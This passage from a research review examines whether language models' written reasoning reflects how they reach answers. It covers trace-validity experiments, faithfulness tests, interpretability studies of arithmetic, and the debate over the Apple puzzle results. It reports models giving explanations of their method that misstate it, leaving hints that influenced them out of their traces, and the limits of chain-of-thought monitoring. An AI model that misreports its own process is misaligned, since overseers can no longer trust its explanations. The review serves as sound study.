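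Puduppully and colleagues' counts for 23 operations show that the model was right 94% of the time when its trace was valid and 32% of the time when it was invalid. We would expect this difference if the model used its steps, but harder problems could also cause both invalid traces and wrong answers.

A few traces marked valid led to wrong answers, but most of these seem to be due to a limitation of the checker. It tests which quantities a step uses, but not how the step combines them. In one example, the checker accepted a trace in which the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile.

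### Why swapping failed and jumbling worked

On the word problems, the model trained on swapped traces did slightly worse than the model trained without traces. Both were nearly perfect on very short problems and close to the 15% baseline on long ones. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer word problems need more operations in sequence, while the unfamiliar mazes only rearranged a grid of fixed size. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83% on the familiar kind of maze.

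In the jumbled condition, the tokens in the first sentences of each training trace were shuffled, and the rest was left intact. The model learned to write an unreadable block followed by ordinary steps. None of its traces passed the checker, yet with 10% of the sentences jumbled, it was as accurate as the model trained on correct traces.

The jumbled block replaces the earliest steps, and a model could plausibly work out those values internally and rely on readable steps for the rest. Even the model trained without traces solved problems of up to five operations at least 98% of the time. Jumbling 30% of the sentences destroyed more of the steps, and accuracy at 15 operations fell to 74.9%. That is still three times the accuracy of the model trained without traces, so a trace can be very useful to a model even when a strict checker rejects all of it.

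Puduppully and colleagues also questioned the common view that a model reasons well if it computes only what the question needs. The model may be following the style of its training examples. Earlier researchers had taken this behavior as evidence of planning in models trained on iGSM, but those models had learned from traces with no unnecessary steps. When every training trace computed all the quantities in the problem, only 40% of the model's traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% under the usual training.

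### How far this carries over to large models

Puduppully and colleagues say that their results on small models should not be extrapolated directly to leading systems. Their figure of 31.6% is not an estimate of how often a commercial model's steps are wrong. The models in both studies learned one type of problem in one rigid format, whereas large models learn from a wide variety of written working. No developer deliberately trains a commercial model on swapped traces.

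The small models learned only from valid traces, and their training didn't reward hiding anything, yet their traces became unreliable on problems longer than those in training. So an evaluator who finds that a large model's steps are valid on easy problems can't assume they will be valid on hard ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their comparison with a larger pretrained model, Qwen3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and reported largely consistent results. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering experiment in which pretrained Llama and Qwen models did better when trained on incorrect traces with correct answers than when trained on correct traces. These results show what a model can learn from, but they don't show how an ordinary reasoning model uses the text it writes.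 Kambhampati worked on all of these studies, so independent replications would be valuable.

### Correct steps and a wrong answer

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found the opposite mismatch. They gave logical operators invented names and put each operator's truth table in the prompt. For example, "A BLIF B" is true only if A is true and B is false. The models had to evaluate chains of up to ten operations, such as ((A BLIF B) BLIF C) BLIF D.

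Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on 450 chains of seven operations. In all 31, it carried out every step correctly, reached "True" at the last one, and then gave "False" as its answer. Rao and colleagues showed each of these traces to Claude in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had produced. It answered correctly every time.

The unfamiliar names don't explain this, since some of the errors came from the familiar operator IF-THEN, and one invented operator, ZENT, had the same truth table as the ordinary "exclusive or". The effect was quite narrow. GPT-4o and o3-mini made almost no errors on chains of this length, and Claude made far fewer on chains of eight operations than on chains of seven.

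The prompt may have contributed to these errors. It asked for only "True" or "False", but Claude wrote out several hundred tokens of steps. When a different prompt provided blanks for each truth-table lookup and for the final answer, Claude made no errors on 300 chains of seven operations, compared with 34 under the original prompt. A reader could catch this kind of failure by comparing the last line of the working with the answer.

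A model's answer can also contradict its written steps after a user expresses doubt. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without giving new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about tonsils. When the user asked "Are you sure?", its chain of thought again arrived at C, but it replied D.

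On one set of general-knowledge questions, when Qwen3-32B's reply first became wrong, its chain of thought still ended in the right answer 50.7% of the time. With reasoning turned off, the figure was 12.8%. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that reasoning creates this gap between the chain of thought and the reply. But reasoning also made the model much less likely to give in, so its reply became wrong on 12.0% of questions instead of 30.1%. Multiplying these figures gives a right chain of thought with a wrong reply on roughly 6% of questions with reasoning and 4% without. Much of the difference between 50.7% and 12.8% therefore comes from the wrong replies that reasoning prevented.

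They also measured the answer probabilities immediately after the chain of thought. In 84% of the mismatched cases across their tests of Qwen3-32B, the correct letter was the most probable next token. The steps had evidently influenced the model, but something then overrode them as it wrote the reply.

### When another model judges the steps

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports mismatches between a model's answers and its reasoning on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The model attempted 160 puzzles three times each, and a second model read only the reasoning and scored whether it showed an understanding of the concept. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, a right answer came with flawed reasoning or a wrong answer came with sound reasoning.

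The 38% figure depends on the judge's accuracy. If the reasoning and the answer were always both correct or both incorrect, but the judge misgraded one trace in five, the study would still find a mismatch in 20% of cases. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak judge models easily accept wrong answers when the reasoning is fluent, and that well-written but misleading reasoning can fool strong ones too. The checkers for mazes and word problems don't have this weakness, but they work only on artificial tasks.

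ConceptARC also tests something slightly different from following a procedure. A solver can understand that a puzzle is about, say, moving a shape to the edge of a grid, and still misplace one square. Such a mismatch looks like an execution error and doesn't suggest that the reasoning played no part in the answer.

### Planted hints and altered steps

None of these comparisons directly measures faithfulness, because they look only at a finished trace and a finished answer. Researchers test faithfulness by changing something and seeing how that affects the answer.

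One way to test a trace is to plant a hint. A researcher asks a model for 36 + 59 with and without a note saying that a colleague got 94. If the note changes the answer from 95 to 94 and the trace doesn't mention the note, the trace has left out something that caused the answer, which is strong evidence that it is unfaithful. Passing the test is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a trace could include the planted hint and still omit other influences.

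The other method is to delete or alter steps. The researcher might cut the trace off after the units column and have the model answer immediately, or change "carry 1" to "carry 0" and let it continue. If the answer becomes 85, the answer depended on the written carry. If it stays at 95, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the error.

If changing a written step changes the answer in the expected way, that shows the model used the step on that occasion. The trace may still leave out other things that affected the answer.

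*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that models' plausible explanations could leave out factors that had influenced the answer. For *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut short and corrupted models' written reasoning. According to Puduppully and colleagues, the answer often stayed the same, but this depended a good deal on the task.

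Those were older models that wrote short chains of thought. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reported that reasoning models also leave out important influences on their answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Weiyan Shi and others found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open reasoning models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy.

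This means that many steps were dispensable, though the remaining 40% to 70% may have contributed to the answer. The finding is evidence against treating every line as part of the explanation. People's working also contains lines that could be crossed out without changing the answer, such as those that restate the problem or check a result that was already right.

### Whether to call the text reasoning

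Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling a model's intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". They think these words encourage users to trust answers that come with convincing text, and lead researchers to study what the steps appear to mean instead of how they help. They accept that writing intermediate tokens improves performance, but object to the idea that a person can read those tokens as an account of how the model reached its answer.

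Written steps seem to pose a real risk of misleading users. Kambhampati and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who couldn't verify an answer saw it either alone or with its written steps. Seeing the steps made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not the answer was right.

One of their arguments is weaker. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote "aha" partway through a problem, and its developers treated this as a moment of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that nothing changes inside the model then, because the next forward pass only has one more token to read. But when a model writes the 1 it has to carry in an addition, that is also only one more token, and without it the next column comes out wrong. The deletion test could show whether "aha" has a comparable effect.

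They offer another description of the text, as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, the model writes some text $A$ such that

$$P(\text{success} \mid T + A) > P(\text{success} \mid T)$$

The text $A$ might be readable steps, a mixture of languages or a string that means nothing to people. This account fits the swapped mazes well, but it is also compatible with the ordinary view of written steps. A correct column addition also raises the probability of success, because it records the carries.

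The best evidence that the content of the written steps often matters comes from tasks that need more sequential operations than a single forward pass allows. On word problems with 15 operations, the model trained on correct traces was right 98.8% of the time, and the models with irrelevant traces or none at most a quarter of the time. In another of Rao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o evaluated two-step chains of an unfamiliar operator correctly 33% of the time when told to give only the answer and 100% when told to show its steps. Pai and Xian's MD5 runs also collapsed when software removed the model's earlier reasoning.

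Puduppully and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that models have difficulty hiding what they are doing from a monitor when the task requires a chain of thought. They add that written steps can be necessary and still be wrong. Their own model needed its steps most on the longest problems, where they were also most often invalid.

The assumption that the written steps produce the answer is weakest for sums like 36 + 59, which a model can do without writing anything. It is much safer for long calculations, where the intermediate values have to be stored somewhere. Even then, the model may store them in a form that a reader would misunderstand, and reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome does little to discourage this. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages faithful chains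 of thought.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees with Kambhampati. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and that anyone can read the chain of thought behind its 2026 proof of a famous result in geometry. But OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another model, so a reader who checks every line is checking text that the model never used to get its answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their leading models, so outside researchers can't delete or alter the steps to see whether the answers change.

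## What happens inside the model when it calculates

Researchers who have a model's parameters can study its calculations without relying on the text it writes. As the model processes "36 + 59 =", each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can record all of them. The recording is hard to interpret because it contains so many numbers, and none is labeled with what it represents, such as a carried digit. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons in each (a neuron here is one number in a layer's small network), for a total of 458,752 neurons for every token.

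### Reading a value and changing it

One way to interpret activations is probing. A researcher fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to predict some quantity from the activations, then tests the formula on new inputs. For column addition, the quantity could be the carry from the units to the tens.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the carry, but not that the model uses one. The activations might record only the digits 6 and 9. The probe could then compute the carry itself, by using a weighted sum to add the digits and checking whether the total reaches 10, even if the model never does so.

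The other method is intervention, in which a researcher changes the activations and lets the model continue. Suppose the researcher changes them so that the probe reads "no carry". If the answer drops from 95 to 85, the model was using the carry. In a common version called activation patching, the researcher records activations while the model does one sum and inserts them while it does another.

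Changing a value inside the model gives stronger evidence that the model uses it than reading the value does, because the change tests whether the value affects the answer. The two methods can give different results. Dai and Fan could read the count at the end of the prompt, but the answer stayed the same when they changed it there.

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, build intervention into the definition of competence. They start with a diagram, $G$, of which properties of the input should determine the answer. They then intervene on the model $M$ and compare its answers with those the diagram predicts:

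$$C(M\mid G)=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\,S\big(M(x\mid do(z)),\;G(x\mid do(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $do(z)$ means setting the represented properties to the values $z$, and $S$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. A model competent at addition should change its answer when an intervention changes the represented digits, and keep it when only something irrelevant changes, such as the font. Davies and colleagues tried this only on BERT and RoBERTa, two small models from 2018 and 2019, with tasks about relations between words.

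The results of interventions can be hard to interpret. When researchers removed information about grammar from BERT's early layers, later layers could often recover it, probably because the method removed only the part that could be extracted with a weighted sum. An intervention that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a value. An intervention that makes the model fail can also mislead, since it may have damaged something else. A specific change that the researcher predicted, such as the answer changing from 95 to 85, is much more convincing than just any wrong answer.

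### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable properties of the input, and mapped how these features influenced one another.

The map showed two parallel paths for adding 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit exactly. Its feature for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

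Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. The estimate already accounts for the carry, so the model doesn't need a separate step for it. If the estimate were more than 5 too low, the model would answer 85 instead of 95, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. An evaluator who saw only the 85 couldn't tell which mistake produced it.

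The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95 from 36 + 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. These are the correct steps for column addition, but they aren't how the model reached the answer. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

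This is strong evidence against treating a model's explanation of its method as a report of that method. It is less relevant to a chain of thought, because Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. If Claude had written the column steps first, it might have used them.

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end minute of a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998. This is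 good evidence that the model uses the feature to add here, though nobody had asked it to.

The map is incomplete, however. The method doesn't explain how attention selects earlier tokens, and in some other experiments, the team had to amplify features to several times their normal strength to change an answer. The researchers also chose the feature labels.

### Heuristics in four open models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or by recalling answers they have seen. They concluded that the models instead use a "bag of heuristics", a combination of many simple rules. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, with short prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

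Activation patching on Llama 3 8B showed that a few attention operations copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the small networks in the second half of the layers produced the answer. When the researchers kept these parts and replaced all other activations with their averages, the model favoured the right answer 96% as strongly as before. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, accounted for most of the later layers' contribution to the answer.

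Many of these neurons responded to recognisable patterns. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and made the tokens for those answers more likely. Others responded when the first number was even or fell in a certain range. No single neuron picks out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but many each make it slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely token.

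Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most influential neurons to at least one rule of this kind. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. It fell much further when they switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem, which supports the claim that the rules work in combination.

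The account explains mistakes less well. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, whereas they should have had fewer if the model fails when it has too few rules for a problem. The neurons favoured the right answer slightly less strongly on the problems it got wrong. This difference helps to explain the failures after the fact, but it wouldn't let an evaluator predict them from a list of the rules.

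The researchers acknowledge that they chose the categories of rules themselves, so they could have missed a method that doesn't look like any human rule. These models treat a number such as 226 as a single token. Column addition needs separate digits, so it is not surprising that the models don't use it. Models that split numbers into digits may work differently.

### Numbers on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. They argue that the models represent each number as a position on several circles at once and add numbers by combining rotations, like moving the hand of a clock.

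The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a straight line records each number's rough size. On the circle with period 10, each whole number is a tenth of a turn from the next, so 6, 36 and 96 share a position. Adding two numbers means adding their angles.

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 5 |
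| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The circle with period 10 makes the last digit much more reliable, even though the circle with period 100 also encodes it. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10 they are 36° apart. The Anthropic researchers found a similar combination of an exact last digit and a less precise estimate of size. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that ordinary decimal digits work in a similar way, since the units digit repeats every 10 and the tens digit every 100.

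The evidence for the circles is good. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' activations for a number with the values their formula predicted, and this restored the right answer almost as well as inserting the real activations. A formula fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. In GPT-J, removing the part of the activations that the formula describes hurt addition about as much as removing all the activations for that number.

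The evidence that the models add by trigonometry is weaker. Early in the calculation the activations represent 36 and 59 on the circles, and later they represent 95. The step between could use the identity

$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$$

but Kantamneni and Tegmark say they couldn't isolate this step in the network. They also accept that it may be one of several methods working together. The representation of the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, even though Llama was right on 98% of the sums and the others on about 80%.

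The two studies may be describing the same computation in different terms. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6 looks like a heuristic when researchers list the inputs that activate it, and like part of a clock when they plot its activity as a wave. Nikankin and colleagues think periodic features are only part of the mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat them as its core. These experiments show which parts of the network matter and roughly what they respond to, but they don't settle whether the whole mechanism should be called an algorithm.

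### A general circuit behind memorised answers

Researchers have described the complete method that a much smaller network uses to calculate. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 70 + 60 gives 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs.

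It learned to add by rotation. For each possible answer $c$, it computes a score close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ takes five values and the $\alpha_k$ are weights. Every wave reaches its peak when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. A single wave would give some wrong answers almost the same score, but these near misses differ from wave to wave, so the right answer wins clearly when the network adds the waves up.

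Nanda and colleagues found the relevant trigonometric terms in the network's parameters and activations, and confirmed their role by removing them. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing only the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. This is about as strong as internal evidence gets, because the parts outside the proposed method contributed nothing useful.

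How the network learned this method is just as relevant to competence. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most new pairs, so it seemed to have only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The rotation circuit was already forming before that rise. Nanda and colleagues tracked it by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies left in place. This measure improved steadily while the full network was still failing on new pairs. The sudden rise came later, as a part of training that shrinks unneeded parameters removed the memorised answers.

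For a time, the network contained a general method for addition and still gave wrong answers. Millière and Rathkopf use this case to illustrate what they call mechanistic interference, where one process in a network disrupts another that would have succeeded alone. On the internal account of capability, the network could already add. Harding and Sharadin would probably disagree, since no prompt would have made it add reliably.

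This network did only one task, and a researcher could check every possible input. The same methods are far harder to apply to a language model, where the neurons that matter for addition can also be used for other tasks.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

An accurate model can also have learned less than its accuracy suggests. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which they call the state, determine how the bodies move from then on.

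They trained the model further on small sets of examples and looked at how it extended them to new cases. They didn't try to read the state from the activations, because several quantities may be readable there and a probe can't show which of them the model relies on. If the model organises orbits by their state, it should treat two orbits with similar states alike when it learns a new task. It often didn't, and its predictions could also be similar for orbits with very different states.

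They also trained the model to predict gravitational force, which in Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. With 1% of the forces in our own solar system as training examples, it predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five sets of systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had been given the true state.

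Three larger general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had trouble with a related test. They were given a few force values without being told what the numbers were, and they couldn't work out the rest, although their training data certainly included Newton's law. The test partly measures whether a model recognises an unlabelled problem, so failing it doesn't show that a model can't apply the law when told to.

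In a similar experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and then had it reconstruct the board. The board it produced was often wrong, yet allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that such models instead learn what their training requires, which here was enough information to choose a legal next move.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the orbit model failed to learn Newton's law but attribute the failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model began training with no information about which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only roughly where the intervals lay. A model needs accurate positions to compute the distance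 between two bodies, and it needs that distance to compute the force.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simplified orbits, with positions given as ordinary numbers and random noise added. What these models learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it could read the force better than the shape. The researchers call the 100-position models Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the two-position models Newtonian.

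This shows that the original failure isn't a general limit of transformers. It is weaker evidence that the second kind of model calculates with forces, because Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't change the model's internal representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed. The force in their set-up depends only on the planet's position, so a probe might be able to reconstruct it from a detailed record of position.

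The Keplerian models also made better long-range predictions. An ellipse is a general rule for one planet around one sun, and a model that uses it is competent to predict such orbits, but the rule gives no way to calculate what happens when a third heavy body arrives. A model's failure to predict forces counts against the claim that it has learned mechanics, but not against its competence at the original task of predicting positions.

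### Whether the method has to be the human one

Millière and Rathkopf would object to concluding from the studies of addition that language models can't really add. They call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a model's method lacks generality whenever it differs substantially from the human one, however well the model performs. In their view, competence depends on how general and flexible a method is, so a model with a general method for addition would be competent even if no person had ever added that way.

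They consider the reply that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and that models learn from human text, so the human method is the right standard. They answer that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but shouldn't be a requirement. (They borrow this idea from the philosopher Ali Boyle.)

This seems right for addition. People also use different methods, and someone who adds 36 and 59 by working out 36 + 60 − 1 is competent even though they never carry from the units. Whether Claude's method is good enough depends on the standard. Estimating the size of the total and working out the last digit can be enough if only the right total matters. But Claude didn't meet the standard of doing column addition when it answered in one word, although it described that procedure correctly.

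One can deny that a patchwork of heuristics amounts to competence without being chauvinistic, because nothing ensures that the heuristics will cover the next problem. Nikankin and colleagues make this point when they contrast Llama 3's imperfect arithmetic with the robustness of a true algorithm. Millière and Rathkopf could agree, since they also deny competence to a giant table of memorised sums, the arithmetic equivalent of Block's machine. The disagreement is about whether a particular model's method is general, which is a question for experiments.

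Calling the pieces heuristics doesn't settle whether the model can carry out the procedure, because partial rules can combine to give an exact answer. "Between 90 and 99" and "ends in 5" together leave only 95. Column addition also relies on memorised single-digit sums, but the same sums work in every column, so longer numbers need more steps but no new rules. A model with separate rules for answers between 150 and 180, between 180 and 210, and so on would need new rules for answers above the range it had learned.

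### What would show a general method

The most useful finding would be that a model reuses the same parts on new and longer problems. Suppose a researcher finds the part of a model that handles 6 + 9 in the units column. If the model uses a general column method, replacing that part with the part for 9 + 9 should change the result in the same way in any column, including columns further left than any in training. If the change works only in the units, or only for numbers of familiar size, the model probably has a patchwork of narrower methods. The *Polymer* experiment gives some evidence of reuse, because it showed the same feature at work in a different kind of text, but it concerned only the last digit.

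The proposed method should also be sufficient. Researchers can test this by disabling everything else in the model and checking whether it still gets the right answers over the whole range they claim the method covers. Nanda and colleagues' network came close to passing this test. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* is less conclusive because it located and tested its circuit using only problems that the model had answered correctly. A good account should also predict which new problems the model will get wrong.

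None of these tests is easy with current tools. Researchers mostly find the quantities they thought to look for, and their descriptions leave out part of the computation. The studies of addition in language models cover short sums that the model answers at once. A long procedure can take thousands of forward passes, and much of its state may be in the text the model has written so far. Even a complete account of how a model computes 36 + 59 wouldn't show whether it keeps track of where it is over the 196 tool calls of an MD5 calculation.

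## What a failed attempt shows

For part of its training, the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied contained a working circuit for modular addition but still got most new sums wrong. An evaluator who saw only its answers would have concluded that it had learned no general method. Usually nobody has examined the circuits of a model that fails a test, so the evaluator has to judge from behaviour alone whether something other than incompetence explains the failure.

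### Demands that aren't part of the competence

Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the assumption that a model must lack a competence if it fails a test of it. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail: task demands, limits on how much the model can compute before it answers, and interference between its internal mechanisms.

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires that isn't part of the competence being tested. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is sensitive to agreement between subject and verb. The researcher could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask it to reply with 1 or 2 for the better sentence. Or the researcher could ask nothing, and check whether the model makes the grammatical sentence more probable:

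$$\log P(\text{every child has studied}) > \log P(\text{every child have studied})$$

Hu and Frank (2024) tried both methods on models of several sizes. Comparing probabilities often gave better scores than prompting. The prompt requires the model to judge two sentences and match its judgment to a number, and a speaker can get grammatical agreement right without doing either.

Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the competence in question. Whether it is independent depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who plans to use the model as a proofreader needs explicit judgments, so a prompt that asks for them is a fair test for that use.

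Comparisons between models and people can go wrong when the two face different demands. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested agreement in sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as "The dogs that the boy who the teachers like feeds are hungry", and people did better than models. Lampinen (2023) pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. The examples probably made the task clear, since so few are very unlikely to have taught the models English grammar.

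It is harder to say what counts as auxiliary in a dispute about analogies. Webb and colleagues (2023) gave models letter puzzles, such as what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. Models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then changed the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. For example, if the new alphabet starts D K A T R M and DKA becomes DKR, then KAT should become KAM. The last letter still moves two places, so Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lacked a general competence in analogy.

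Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the new version also tests counting. A model has to find T in the shuffled alphabet and count two places forward. They argued that models couldn't count well without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to keep track of places, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf think this difference could explain the drop.

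Asking the model to name the letter two places after T in the shuffled alphabet would help to settle whether counting is the problem. If it can do that but still gets the analogy wrong, the failure isn't due to counting. The counting defence also looks weaker for recent models, because two places is far below the limits that Dai and Fan usually found. Some of the models they tested kept their place for much longer when each step had its own label, as the letters of an alphabet do.

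### Too little computation, or the wrong circuit

A model can also fail because it is allowed too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf cite Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), who found that a reasoning model did better on hard mathematics and science questions when it could write more before answering.

Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it produces a token, so it can compute for longer without writing extra text. In one test, someone putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars because something was too big, and the model has to fill in what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". The question and the required answer stayed the same, so only the amount of computation can explain the change.

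Nanda and colleagues' network is the main example of interference. Millière and Rathkopf add, citing Zhong and colleagues (2023), that even a fully trained network of this kind can contain several circuits for the same task. A rough circuit could then make an exact one's answer wrong. Interference is the hardest of these factors to rule out because checking for it requires access to the model's internals.

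### The Apple puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. Newspapers and AI researchers argued for months about the failures it reported.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that MAKER later solved with 20 disks. To move the largest of $n$ disks, a player first has to move the other $n-1$ out of the way, and afterwards has to move them back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest possible number of moves, then

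$$M(n) = 2M(n-1)+1, \qquad M(1)=1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M(n)=2^n-1$$

In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding and jumping forwards, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves with $n$ of each colour. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

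Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size. The model had to output the full list of moves, and a program checked every one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. On the other puzzles, models could fail when the solution required far fewer moves, 24 in Checker Jumping and 11 in River Crossing.

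The researchers also compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answered without a long chain of thought. On the smallest puzzles the non-reasoning versions did as well or better, on medium ones the reasoning versions did better, and on large ones both scored zero.

The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got larger, until they came close to the size at which they started to fail. Then they began to write less, although they mostly had plenty of their token allowance left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

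In the test most relevant to procedures, the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle. The models only had to carry it out, yet they failed at about the same sizes as before. If the models already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, being given the algorithm would not have helped them. To address this possibility, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which is less well known, and got much the same result.

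This is good evidence that the models failed at execution. Sinha and colleagues also separate execution from planning. Shojaee and colleagues go further and conclude that reasoning models fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity. That conclusion depends on whether anything else about the test could have caused the failures.

### Whether the models ran out of room

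The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the tests had measured limits on output rather than on reasoning. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) A list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens per move, and the models could output at most 64,000 tokens. The table shows the length of the list and the chance of completing it at two fixed rates of accuracy per move.

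| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
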